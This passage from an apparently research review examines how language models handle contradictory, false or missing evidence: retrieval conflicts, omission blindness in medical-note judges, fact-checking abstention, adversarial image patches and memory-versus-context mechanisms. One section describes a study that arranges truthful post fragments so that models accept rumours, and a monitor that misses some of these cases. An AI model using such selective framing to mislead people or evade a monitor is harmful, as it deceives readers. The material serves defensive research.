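A system might also check its passages for disagreements. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ECON*, found that models raised few false alarms but missed many conflicts. When GPT-4 reported a conflict between two sentences, it was right 91.8% of the time, but it detected only 65.6% of the conflicts. Some edits made to mislead were easier to detect than ordinary conflicts, provided the original passage was also present. When the models had to answer from conflicting passages, Claude 3 Sonnet chose one side without giving a reason 23.7% of the time, and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku did so 38.1% of the time. These models are old, and GPT-4's figures may understate what current ones can do.

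### Should the model trust its own knowledge instead?

False documents can replace a model's correct knowledge with errors. Having the model answer from memory when it disagrees with a document would prevent many of these errors, but would make the model much worse at questions about specific paragraphs, such as those in SQuAD. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy would rise from 42.0% to 91.5% on NQ-Swap but fall from 94.2% to 31.2% on SQuAD.

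A model's memory also becomes outdated. *DRAGged into Conflicts* had experts examine the Google search results for 458 questions. They attributed conflicts to outdated information in 62 cases and to misinformation in only 5. For example, pages disagreed about whether 35, 37 or 38 countries recognised same-sex marriage, depending on when they were written. Preferring the model's memory would often be the wrong way to settle such a conflict. The researchers chose questions likely to produce disagreement, so these numbers don't show how common each kind of conflict is in ordinary searches.

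Jin and colleagues let the user's instructions decide how much weight memory gets. Their method computes three sets of probabilities for the next token $v$. One comes from the ordinary prompt, one from a prompt that tells the model to follow the documents, and one from prompts without documents. It combines them as

$$p_{\text{final}}(v) \propto p_{\text{user}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{p_{\text{mem}}(v)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

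A positive $\lambda$ shifts the answer towards the documents and a negative one shifts it towards memory. Suppose the ordinary prompt gives Fuji a probability of 70% and Everest 30%. The documents alone give Fuji 80% and Everest 20%, while memory alone gives Fuji 20% and Everest 80%. With $\lambda = -0.5$, the method halves the weight of Fuji and doubles that of Everest, so Everest becomes more probable, at 63%. The value of $\lambda$ depends on how strongly the documents and memory disagree, how confident each prediction is and whether the user asked for the truth or for what the documents say.

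For Qwen2.5-14B, the method raised average accuracy on the misleading sets from 30.0% to 73.9% but lowered it on the supportive sets from 86.2% to 81.4%. If those sets were representative, the method would raise overall accuracy whenever more than about one question in ten came with misleading documents.

The threshold is very different for another method, which improves overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of questions come with altered documents. Chen and colleagues had Gemini give the answer from the documents, give its own answer, identify the premise behind any conflict and then decide. Accuracy with altered documents rose from 63.0% to 78.1%, but accuracy with intact ones fell from 84.9% to 67.2%. Telling the model to override the context when it conflicted with established facts was enough to raise accuracy with altered documents to 73.5%.

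Whether either method is worth using thus depends on how often the documents are wrong, which nobody can read off a single question. Pham and Tran turn this into a general argument. Let $\pi$ be the share of contexts that are right, and let $S(1)$ and $S(0)$ be a system's average scores on right and wrong contexts. If the system doesn't take $\pi$ into account, its overall score is

$$S(\pi) = \pi S(1) + (1-\pi)S(0),$$

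which is a straight line. A system that always repeats its documents scores 80 if they are right 90% of the time, but −40 if they are right 30% of the time. If its memory is right 60% of the time, always answering from memory scores 20 in both cases. Neither rule is best everywhere, and a system that knows $\pi$ can at least switch between them.

A model can better resolve a conflict between its memory and the retrieved documents by estimating the odds that each is right. Suppose memory is right 60% of the time, the documents are right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the odds favoring the documents over memory are $0.95 \times 0.4$ to $0.05 \times 0.6$, or about 13 to 1. If the documents are right only half the time, the odds become 2 to 3 and memory is the better choice. Evidence about the particular question, such as a recent publication date or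 the model's confidence in a fact, also shifts the odds.

The size of the disagreement can't replace such evidence, because it doesn't show which side is mistaken. The existing method AdaCAD gives the context more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. Pham and Tran found that this weight was nearly the same whether Llama's own answer was right or wrong (0.375 against 0.367). On questions that Llama could answer without help, AdaCAD gave wrong answers for 69.7% of the false contexts, compared with 19.9% for ordinary prompting. It amplified correct contexts too, and had the highest score of any method on them.

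Pham and Tran's system first has the model write down what it knows. A small trained network then estimates how reliable each statement is, and the operator supplies $\pi$. With $\pi$ set to the true share of right contexts, the system beat the best existing method by up to 26 points on GRACE. The advantage disappeared when nearly all contexts were right, because following them was then already the best rule.

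The system works less well outside the benchmark it was trained on. In an outside test where 89% of the documents contained changes, it scored −29.1 with Llama, while a method that ignored the documents and often abstained scored −9.5. It also did worse than ordinary prompting on questions about housing law. Qwen's own answers to these questions were wrong 60% of the time, and a prior can show when to rely on memory but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

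An operator also has to estimate $\pi$. Checking a sample of past questions would give an estimate for honest errors, but an attacker who plants new documents can quickly make that estimate wrong.

### The same passage as text and as an image

Evidence should carry the same weight whether it is given as text or as an image of that text. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested this with 13 models that accept both. They asked each question five times without documents and kept only the questions that the model answered the same way every time. They then supplied a passage supporting a different answer, either as text or as an image of the text. On one set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the image about 2.5 times as often as the text. GPT-4o followed images more often on that set and text more often on another, while the LLaVA models followed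 text more often on both.

Lee and colleagues next gave models a text and an image that supported two different false answers. Which one a model followed often depended on their order. InternVL3-8B favored whichever came second. It followed the text about 28 times as often as the image when the image came first, and the image nearly four times as often as the text when the text came first. Reversing the order switched the preferred format of 8 of the 13 models on one set of questions and 6 on the other.

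How a model resolves a conflict between a web page and a screenshot may therefore depend on which one the software puts last. Telling the models to treat both formats alike helped little, and training them on examples of conflicting evidence reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it.

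## When is missing evidence the greater danger?

A blank patch in a photograph shows where information is missing, as an erasure does in the coding argument. Omissions from written text usually leave no such sign. If someone removes a sentence from a report, a reader can detect the omission only by working out what the report should have contained. If someone adds a false sentence, it is on the page for the reader to check. A missing fact can therefore be harder for a document-review system to catch than a false one.

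### Checking medical notes

Some doctors use AI scribes, programs that turn a consultation into a draft medical note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors. The usual automated check is a judge, a second language model that compares the note with a transcript of the consultation. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether such judges detect omissions.

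The researchers needed notes with exactly one known error. They couldn't use clinicians' notes uncorrected, because all 98 that they audited had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. So they had one model list the facts in each transcript and other models audit the list, and they used the list to correct the note. They then made flawed copies of the corrected notes. In 293 pairs the copy lacked one fact, such as a patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and in 202 it contained one added or altered fact. Removing a fact completely was often difficult, because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Some copies therefore kept a fragment of the fact, or a full restatement of it under another heading.

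The paired score is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed note below its intact version, with ties counting as half. A judge that orders 40 of 100 pairs correctly, reverses 20 and ties on 40 scores 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A judge in commercial use scored 0.886 on added or altered content and 0.518 on omissions. This comparison is unfair because the judge's prompt included a line saying that omissions were not errors. But deleting that line changed the omission score to 0.505, and adding an instruction to report omissions raised it only to 0.556. Eight simpler judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions, even though four of them had instructions to look for missing information.

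Even these scores overstate how well the judges would do in practice, where there is no intact version to compare with. On single notes, one of the eight designs flagged 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of intact ones. Different wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimisation didn't produce a usable detector.

Fox and colleagues improved detection by replacing the open question of whether anything was missing with specific checks. In their first method, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another step grades each fact's importance, and the judge then decides separately whether the note contains each one. Flagging every note that lacked a critical fact caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. The second method asks one model to list and check the facts in a single call and allows it to reason.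 It caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones. Both methods still miss most omissions, and they almost never catch a removed fact that the note restates elsewhere (none for the first method, 4 of 57 for the second). Some of those misses are defensible, because the fact is still in the note.

The list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. An ordinary judge that received the list but still gave one overall score improved from 0.570 to 0.634 on held-out notes. Separate verdicts on each fact raised performance to 0.786.

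Checking the transcript's facts one by one also reverses the usual asymmetry. The first method's paired score was 0.795 on omissions and 0.661 on added or altered content, probably because a list drawn from the transcript has no entry for content invented in the note. This suggests a judge finds errors mainly in the text it goes through item by item. An ordinary judge goes through the note, so it mainly finds added or altered content.

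Human reviewers may not share the asymmetry. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. The task was different, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Models have the same difficulty outside medicine. AbsenceBench, a 2025 test described by Fox and colleagues, gave models both an original document and an edited copy. The models found insertions far more reliably than omissions. Putting a marker wherever text was missing recovered much of the lost accuracy. This fits the coding argument, because the marker turns a hidden omission into a visible erasure. A reviewer of medical notes can't use this remedy, because placing the marker requires knowing where the gap is.

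### Deleted steps and incomplete answer keys

Madiraju found that judges of school arithmetic were similarly lenient towards omissions, though in arithmetic this may not be a fault. Each judge read a worked solution and said whether the answer followed. Some solutions lacked a required step, and others contained an invented supporting fact. The table shows how often the judges called a solution invalid.

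| Judge | Intact solution | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. Madiraju had predicted that they would be more lenient towards invented facts than towards gaps, since the same models had readily used invented premises when answering questions. Three of the judges treated the two kinds of damage alike, and the largest was far more lenient towards the gaps. (Qwen2.5-3B called nearly every solution valid, so its results say little about either.)

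Judges can be right to pass these solutions. A solution that goes from "four boxes of six eggs" to "24 eggs" is valid without the multiplication, and the judges were asked only whether the answer followed. Madiraju's test of damaged working also showed that deletion doesn't always stop a model from solving the problem. In a fairer test of omission blindness, the instructions would state that every step must appear. The test would also include solutions with plain arithmetic errors, to check whether the smaller judges reject anything.

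An incomplete answer key is harder to defend, because correct answers missing from it get marked wrong. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of words that can express a given meaning and asked them to correct the lists. Some lists contained two planted wrong words, others lacked two right ones, and the rest were intact.

| Reviewer | Planted wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Words wrongly added per intact list |
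|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.5 |

The largest model restored more of the missing words, but it also added nearly five times as many words to lists that needed none. Some of those additions may be real synonyms that the reference dictionary lacks. To remove that doubt, the researchers ran a second test in which the reviewer was given 15 words and a rule with a definite answer, such as "contains a double letter". The reviewer could find a missing word just by scanning those 15.

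In that test GPT-5.1 caught 94.3% of the planted words and restored 63.6% of the missing ones, which looks like a much smaller difference. But it also proposed removals on 64.0% of the intact lists and additions on 54.4%. After subtracting these false alarms, Chen and colleagues found a margin of 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing words, the latter too small to distinguish from zero.

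A reviewer can check whether each word on a list belongs there, but to find a missing word it must first think of that word, which the model that wrote the list failed to do. Repeated review therefore tends to remove wrong words without adding the missing ones. In a production system with 43,227 scored items, missing answers outnumbered wrongly included ones by about ten to one, though models also made these classifications.

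The problem nearly disappears when the model can write a rule instead of a list. The researchers scored lists with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when right words are missing or wrong ones are present. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.475 when it listed the words that fit a given rule, and 0.999 when it wrote the rule as a short program that a computer applied to every word. Letting GPT-5.1 reason before it listed the words raised its score from 0.673 to 0.976, perhaps because it could then test the words one at a time. However, no short program can produce all the synonyms of a word, so writing a program won't work for many real answer keys.

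### When the answer should have changed

Omission blindness also affects models that answer questions, and a test that rewards unchanged answers will count it as robustness. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) includes the claim that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005. The evidence gives the year as 1935. If we delete that year from the evidence, it no longer refutes the claim. The correct label then changes from "refuted" to "not enough info", and a model that still answers "refuted" is wrong.

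Atanasova and colleagues deleted sentences and optional phrases from the evidence for many claims and asked people whether the rest was enough. They then tested three small language models trained for fact-checking. The models detected that evidence was missing in 63% of cases when the deleted phrase was part of a date, but in only 21% when it was an adverb.

With only three labels to choose from, a model will sometimes keep its original answer by luck after evidence is deleted. It may also have learned a shortcut that doesn't use the evidence, in which case deleting it can't change the answer. Earlier research had found that models trained on the FEVER dataset could verify some claims from the wording of the claim alone. Training on examples with omissions raised the models' scores for recognising insufficient evidence by up to 17.8 points and their fact-checking scores by up to 2.6.

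Much larger models also give verdicts on too little evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested four recent models on labeling claims as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough information. On one dataset, they gave a firm verdict on 21% to 48% of the claims with conflicting evidence, and at comparable rates on those with insufficient evidence. On a second dataset, three of the four gave firm verdicts more often when evidence was insufficient than when it conflicted.

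In the tax study, by contrast, models abstained more readily on gaps than on contradictions. The instructions may explain the difference. Xu's prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples of it, whereas the models in the tax study could only return a null value, whatever the defect. If so, the contrast between missing and contradictory facts depends partly on which of the two the prompt warns about.

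A translation is much harder to guess than one of three or four labels. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) uses 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver must work out the language's rules to translate new sentences. In a puzzle about Pali, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need it. The researchers made one version of each puzzle without the example whose loss affected the most questions, and another without a randomly chosen example. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, the targeted deletion removed a word that at least one question needed and no other example contained.

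Three models were told to rely only on the examples and to answer "N/A" where these weren't enough. Deletions led GPT-5.4 to abstain on none of the 106 altered puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash on 2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 21. Claude abstained about as often after random deletions as after targeted ones, so its abstentions didn't depend on whether a needed word was missing. On 21 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well after a deletion as before it, even though Gemini, when shown the answer key, judged that the deletion made the puzzle unsolvable. Its score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90%.

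Memorised answers could explain some of these results. The puzzles appeared between 2010 and 2025, and the models got some questions right even without examples. The models might also already know something of the languages, or rebuild a missing word from parts that occur in other words. Majmudar and Filatova don't try to separate these explanations, and their criterion can't detect such rebuilding because it treats each written word as a unit.

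The scores for whole puzzles are also weaker evidence than they appear, because a deletion affects only some of a puzzle's questions. If Gemini was already getting those questions wrong, losing the example couldn't lower its score, and its answers to the other questions could improve by chance. A more direct test would score only the affected questions, in newly written puzzles that no model could have memorised.

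### Losing a whole type of input

Missing evidence can also make the answer itself worse, as it did when black squares covered half of each image given to ResNet-50. Models that combine text with images have a similar problem when the images are unavailable. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on both kinds of input, tested them on text alone, and compared them with models trained only on text.

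The comparison covered 27 combinations of architecture and dataset. In 26 of them, the model with both text and images did best, the model trained on text alone came second, and the model trained on both but tested without images came last. The second and third models received the same text at test time, so missing information can't explain the difference between them. The model trained on both had learned to depend on the images. Losing them lowered its F1 score by 4.74 points on average and by 20.29 in the worst case. The loss tended to be larger in architectures where the text and image parts interact more closely.

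An obvious remedy is to include such gaps in training. Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) tested this in *Fusion or Confusion?* on nine datasets, one with 23 types of input. They simulated missing inputs and compared 19 published methods, several designed for incomplete data, with a simple network that ignores whatever is absent. None of the 19 reliably beat the simple network. Rheude and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that balanced training with missing inputs can be enough without specialized methods.

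We can't compare these results directly with those of Sui and colleagues, because the models and datasets differ. A good score after training with gaps may also be misleading if the test contains the same kind of gaps. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *MissMAC-Bench*, a benchmark for models that recognise emotions from words, voices and faces. They point out that most earlier methods used the same rates of missing data in training and testing, although nobody knows in advance which inputs will fail in use. Their benchmark therefore bans simulated gaps in training and requires each model to handle complete and incomplete inputs with the same weights.

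Lin and colleagues also note that training on deliberately damaged inputs often makes a model worse on complete inputs, much as training on random backgrounds made image classifiers worse on ordinary photographs. None of these studies of missing input types replaced the missing input with a misleading one, so we can't tell from them whether a misleading input would have done more harm than a missing one.

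### True statements that mislead

If someone chooses what to leave out, the remaining statements can all be true and still mislead, as the honest replies did in the town survey. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that does something similar with news.

Their system starts from a rumour about a real event. One language model selects true fragments from public posts about the event, a second arranges them into a sequence of new posts, and a third checks the new posts against the sources and returns them for revision. The posts hint at the rumour without presenting it as fact. Another model then generates a conclusion from the posts before it is given the rumour. Finally, it classifies whether the posts support that rumour.

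In one case, the posts mentioned that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was present near the start of the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, and later that he had died. The model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts didn't give the order of the deaths. In another, posts about a siege in a Sydney café described hostages at the windows and gave a count of 13 people, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages.

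Hu and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours from six events, and 12 of the models accepted more than 65% of them. Selecting and arranging the posts greatly increased acceptance. For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, acceptance was 77.0% with the full system and 26.8% when a single model wrote the posts from one prompt. Acceptance stayed above 50% even when five models voted or when another model reviewed their reports alongside the posts.

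These figures probably overstate how often the models made a clear mistake. A rumour isn't necessarily false, and some of the posts come close to stating it. One set of posts mentioned reports that the suspect in an Ottawa shooting had converted, and the model accepted, as many human readers would, that he was a convert to Islam.

The researchers also tried a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim. Giving the models its result raised the accuracy of their decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The check suits claims about a single fact, such as a number or an identity, which made up about three quarters of the rumours. It could wrongly count against a sound conclusion that depends on combining two posts.

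The monitor also can't detect every misleading selection. Suppose a feed contains three genuine morning reports that a bridge is closed but leaves out the afternoon report that it has reopened. The monitor wouldn't flag the morning reports, because each one supports the claim that the bridge is closed. To discover the problem, a model needs the missing report or another source that mentions the reopening.

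A model may miss an omission even when it has the full story. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies news previews, in which a headline and picture can mislead by leaving out background. Openly available vision-language models often missed the omission because they failed to compare the preview with the full context. The paper proposes training a model to interpret the preview and the full story separately, then compare the two interpretations. This gives the model something definite to check, as the list of facts did for the medical notes.

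## What in the networks and their training produces the difference?

The experiments show when false evidence does more harm than missing evidence, but they mostly don't show why. Possible causes include how attention weights its inputs, the kinds of damaged inputs that networks are trained on, the geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions, and competition between what a model memorized in training and the information in its context. Each explains only some of the results.

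### How attention averages its inputs

An attention layer gives every token a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

The output is the weighted average of the tokens' values. Suppose ten tokens each have a score of 2 and a value of +1, meaning Everest. Each gets a tenth of the weight, and the output is +1. If we delete five of them, the other five get a fifth each, and the output is still +1. If we instead add one token with a score of 6 and a value of −1, meaning Fuji, its weight is $e^6/(e^6 + 10e^2)$, or about 85%. The output becomes 0.155 − 0.845, or −0.69, so the answer changes to Fuji even though ten of the eleven tokens are right.

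The damage depends on the false token's score. A false token with a score of 2 would lower the output only to 0.82. Extra true tokens give little protection against a high score, because a token's weight grows exponentially with its score. A false token outweighs ten true ones once its score passes 4.3, and a hundred once it passes 6.6.

Deletion can do even more damage if the high-scoring token is the true one. If that token names Everest and the other ten name Fuji, the output is +0.69, and deleting that token changes the output to −1. So attention tolerates the loss of tokens that carry little weight or duplicate others, but not the loss of the one token that outweighs the rest.

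The example leaves out most of a real network, where a token's value is a long list of numbers and its score depends on which token is gathering information. A real network also has many layers, each with several attention heads that compute separate weighted averages. A blanked patch usually stays in the sequence as a black token with its own score. If five of the ten tokens go blank, keep their score of 2 and have a value of 0, the output falls to 0.5. Most importantly, the example leaves out where the score of 6 comes from. An attacker can search for pixels that produce a high score, while a false passage may get one just because it matches the question.

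We can test the explanation by making the weights more equal. Halving every score in the example reduces the false token's weight to about 42% and brings the output back to +0.15. Gu and colleagues' "temperature" works the same way, and it made vision transformers harder to fool. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes earlier research that identified attention heads in language models that promote wrong predictions when the context is adversarial.

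But attention can't be the whole cause, because ResNet-50 has none and adversarial patches also made it misclassify images. Attention also doesn't explain why GPT-5 mini reported Alice's two filing statuses only when asked to check the text.

### What training includes

Several common training methods randomly remove parts of the input or the network but keep the correct answer the same. Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each step. Random erasing covers a random rectangle of each training image. Masked prediction hides words or image patches and trains the network to fill them in. A network that relies on any single part will often be wrong under these conditions, so training pushes it to rely on many parts. The network also learns to predict as usual when information is missing.

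The masked-image experiments support this, since both a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer tolerated blanking better after learning to fill in masked parts. The benefit doesn't seem to extend to adversarial changes. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used 40% dropout to train small convolutional networks to tell apart pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. For a typical pair, a small adversarial change fooled the network on about 90% of the test images it had classified correctly. They didn't train matching networks without dropout, so the result shows only that dropout isn't enough to prevent these errors.

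Equivalent training for contradictions would pair a contradictory input with a response that reports the conflict. Nobody seems to have counted how often such pairs appear in ordinary training data. Some must exist, since reviewers and judges write about inconsistent claims, but a model that learns to predict the next word also learns from writers who don't point out contradictions.

Some training data teaches models to answer from a passage even when it is wrong. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents 99,094 examples made by replacing the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. In one, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes to Kiyomori instead of Bernadette Soubirous, and the answer marked correct is "Kiyomori". In another, a man comes from "Amritsar, Illinois". This training is reasonable for a system that has to follow documents newer than its training data,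 but because the target is always the substituted name, the examples never show a model pointing out that a passage looks wrong.

A few interventions are designed to recognise conflicts. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) describes a calibrator that abstains when it detects conflicting evidence, and instructions for a language model to identify a conflict, locate it and give a separate answer for each side. For missing evidence, Atanasova and colleagues improved fact-checkers by adding examples with omissions to their training. Sadowski and Chudziak cite research that used reinforcement learning to teach models to abstain, with limited success on unfamiliar kinds of questions. None of this work isolates the cause of the difference. Isolating it would require comparing two copies of one model, trained on the same data except that one also saw contradictions paired with responses that report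 them.

The accurate models in the tax study flagged most contradictions when asked, so they are able to detect them. Lack of training can explain, at most, why they don't check without being asked. Some recent models reject impossible mechanics problems without being warned, so models can probably learn to do this, although the results don't show which part of training is responsible.

### Random and chosen changes in high dimensions

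Suppose a classifier adds up 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and every input changes by 0.01. An adversary who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all push the total the same way, moving it by 100. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 1. The adversarial effect is 100 times as large, and 100 is the square root of the number of inputs. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi et al., 2015) proves that linear classifiers with $d$ inputs are more robust to random noise than to adversarial changes by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.

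Sutton and colleagues, who include the mathematician Desmond Higham, show how rarely random changes find such a weakness. Let $\epsilon$ be the distance from an image to a flat boundary between two classes. If we add a random change of length at most $\delta$, drawn uniformly from a ball in $n$ dimensions, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2} .$$

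In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 dimensions, a random change ten times as long as the smallest adversarial one crosses the decision boundary at most about once in ten million tries.

They then looked for the effect in trained networks. For each image with a successful adversarial change, they tried 2,000 random changes and recorded whether any of them altered the network's answer.

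| | Small networks, CIFAR-10 pairs | ResNet-50, ImageNet | VGG19, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled by a small adversarial change | 90.0% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Of those, fooled by a random change up to 5 times as large | 2.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Of those, fooled by a random change up to 10 times as large | 40.6% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The 40.6% is far higher than the formula allows. With 2,000 tries per image, random noise should have fooled the small networks on at most about one image in 5,000. Either the real boundaries aren't flat, or the attack missed the smallest adversarial changes because it searched along only one direction for each image. The ImageNet networks, whose inputs have about 150,000 dimensions, fit the theory better.

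Training with random noise barely reduced the small networks' vulnerability to adversarial changes, and heavy noise made them less accurate. In one of the paper's mathematical models, the difference between random and adversarial changes disappears when the two classes touch with no margin between them. Random noise then causes errors at roughly the same rate in any number of dimensions. When the model has a margin, it protects typical images from random noise but not from an adversary, so tests with random noise don't reveal the weakness to adversarial changes.

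The same reasoning probably applies within a single image patch, which has 768 dimensions if it is 16 pixels wide. However, the theorem concerns small changes spread over the whole input, whereas a patch attack makes large changes in one place. The flat-boundary model also predicts that an adversarial change that works well on one image will usually work on others of the same class. Shao's patches do transfer between images in this way, but those of Gu and colleagues hardly ever did.

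In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks tolerate more random change than adversarial change, but that this gap can't explain why they are so fragile, because nearly every classifier has it, including the optimal one. They compare networks with the optimal classifier and prove that in some settings a network withstands only $1/\sqrt{d}$ as much adversarial change, where $d$ is the input dimension.

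Suppose every image in one class has 100 pixels of value +1 and every image in the other has 100 pixels of −1. The optimal classifier uses all the pixels, so an attacker has to move an image halfway to the other class, a distance of 10. A network that uses only one pixel also classifies every intact image correctly, but an attacker can fool it by changing that pixel by a little over 1. Ziqing Lu, one of the researchers, told the University of Iowa (2026) that a trained network is "effectively only looking at a small subset of meaningful features".

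In 18 small linear networks with 12 inputs, the theory predicted that a network would withstand, on average, 33% as much change as the optimal classifier; the measured figure was 36%. On ImageNet, Gao and colleagues altered four pictures of English springers until a network classified them as Afghan hounds. The changes needed were about 6% to 7% of half the distance to the nearest Afghan hound picture; the theory had predicted 3.5% to 8.1%. Half that distance is a doubtful stand-in for what an optimal classifier could withstand, since two photographs of the same dog can differ greatly pixel by pixel.

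These tests measure compression but don't reduce it to see whether the network becomes more robust. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues study a related property, how far the network itself can be simplified. They find that this compressibility can produce a small number of highly sensitive directions.

Feature compression doesn't by itself explain tolerance of missing patches. A network that reads only one pixel would lose all its evidence whenever a blank covered that pixel. Compression could explain a transformer that tolerates losing half an image only if the compressed feature drew on pixels from all over the image.

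High-dimensional geometry explains why searching for the worst change does so much more damage than a random change, but not why contradiction misleads networks even without an adversary. Nobody searched for the most damaging thing to say about Alice's filing status, and most of the wrong backgrounds that misled Xiao and colleagues' networks were chosen at random.

### Memory against context

A false document gives a language model a second candidate answer, which competes with the one from memory to be the next word, whereas a missing document creates no such competition. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, looked for this competition in 31 models by stating, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then asking for the capital of Poland. They decoded a provisional answer from each layer and found that the two candidates separated decisively only in the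 second half of the network. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) also locates conflicts late in the network, in the final layers of models that had learned two versions of the same fact.

Adjusting selected attention heads can change whether a model answers from its stored facts or from a picture that contradicts them. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) tested this on LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images. Strengthening the heads aligned with stored facts and weakening those aligned with the picture raised the model's factual accuracy to 74%, while the reverse lowered it to 16%. The fact was therefore often still available inside the network when the model gave the false answer, as it was in the "found-but-lost" images. The model needed the picture-aligned heads only when the picture contradicted its stored facts.

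Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that the same attention head can carry either memory or context. In the small model Gemma-2b, they identified the four heads whose removal most favoured the context when a single sentence contradicted a capital city the model knew. When they replaced the sentence with a coherent false passage, removing two of those four heads had the opposite effect. Removing one of these two raised the probability of the context's answer by 13 percentage points with the single sentence and lowered it by 17 with the passage.

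Interventions that help separately can also interfere with one another. Given a coherent false passage, Gemma-2b gave the memorised answer a 3% probability. The best single intervention raised this to 12% and the best three together to 24%, but the best ten together reached only 14%. Li and colleagues suggest that changing earlier layers alters what later heads do. Their method therefore runs the model twice. It saves the useful heads' outputs from an unmodified first run and adds scaled copies of them in the second. In the models they tested, this almost completely reversed the preference for the context, even with coherent passages.

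The balance also depends on details that have nothing to do with truth. In Qwen3-14B, changing only the form of the question shifted the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. Fouilhé and colleagues also inserted a short text about plant cells between the false statement and the question. This raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93% in a version of the model Pythia, but lowered it by as much as 39 points in some other models. A coherent passage supporting the false claim raised that share in all 31 models.

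This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether models favour memory or context. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two of these studies. In one, models kept their memorised answer 47% of the time after a name in the passage was swapped. In the other, they followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. Further training also changes how often models give the memorised answer, but not in a consistent direction. The instruction-tuned Ministral-3 gave it 21 percentage points more often than its base version did, while further training made Qwen3 give it 13 points less often.

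Associations learned in training can also override correct information in the prompt. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two scientists fitted a description that ended with a fact ruling one of them out. Different models chose the wrong scientist 2.5% to 37% of the time, often despite answering correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. The researchers argue that associations common in training, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, outweigh a rarer clue in the prompt. Their mathematical model partly assumes this explanation, because it supposes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidates.

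If memory and context compete, a conflict between them shouldn't hurt performance on tasks that need no stored knowledge, and *Task Matters* (2025) found that it didn't. On every other kind of task it tested, models did worse when the context contradicted what they knew. But the tax cases don't fit this account, because both of Alice's filing statuses were in the text and the models had no memory of her. Competition also explains only which answer the model gives, not why it doesn't mention the other one.

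### Carrying on while there is something to use

Models may stay silent about a contradiction because, unlike a gap, it leaves them with something to use at every step, as Sadowski and Chudziak suggest. More generally, models may examine their input only when they can't proceed otherwise.

This explanation fits Madiraju's results with usable premises and the spreadsheet tasks, where conflicting rows don't stop the code from running. It even fits omission blindness, because a judge can finish reading a medical note without needing the omitted allergy. It also explains why a separate request to check the input works so well, since checking is then the task and the model can't complete it by calculating.

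The hypothesis describes a tendency with many exceptions. In the tax cases and the linguistics puzzles, some models usually answered even when they lacked something they needed. Conversely, the small models in Madiraju's experiment often flagged a gap despite having a usable premise, and several recent models reject impossible problems even though they could have carried out the calculations.

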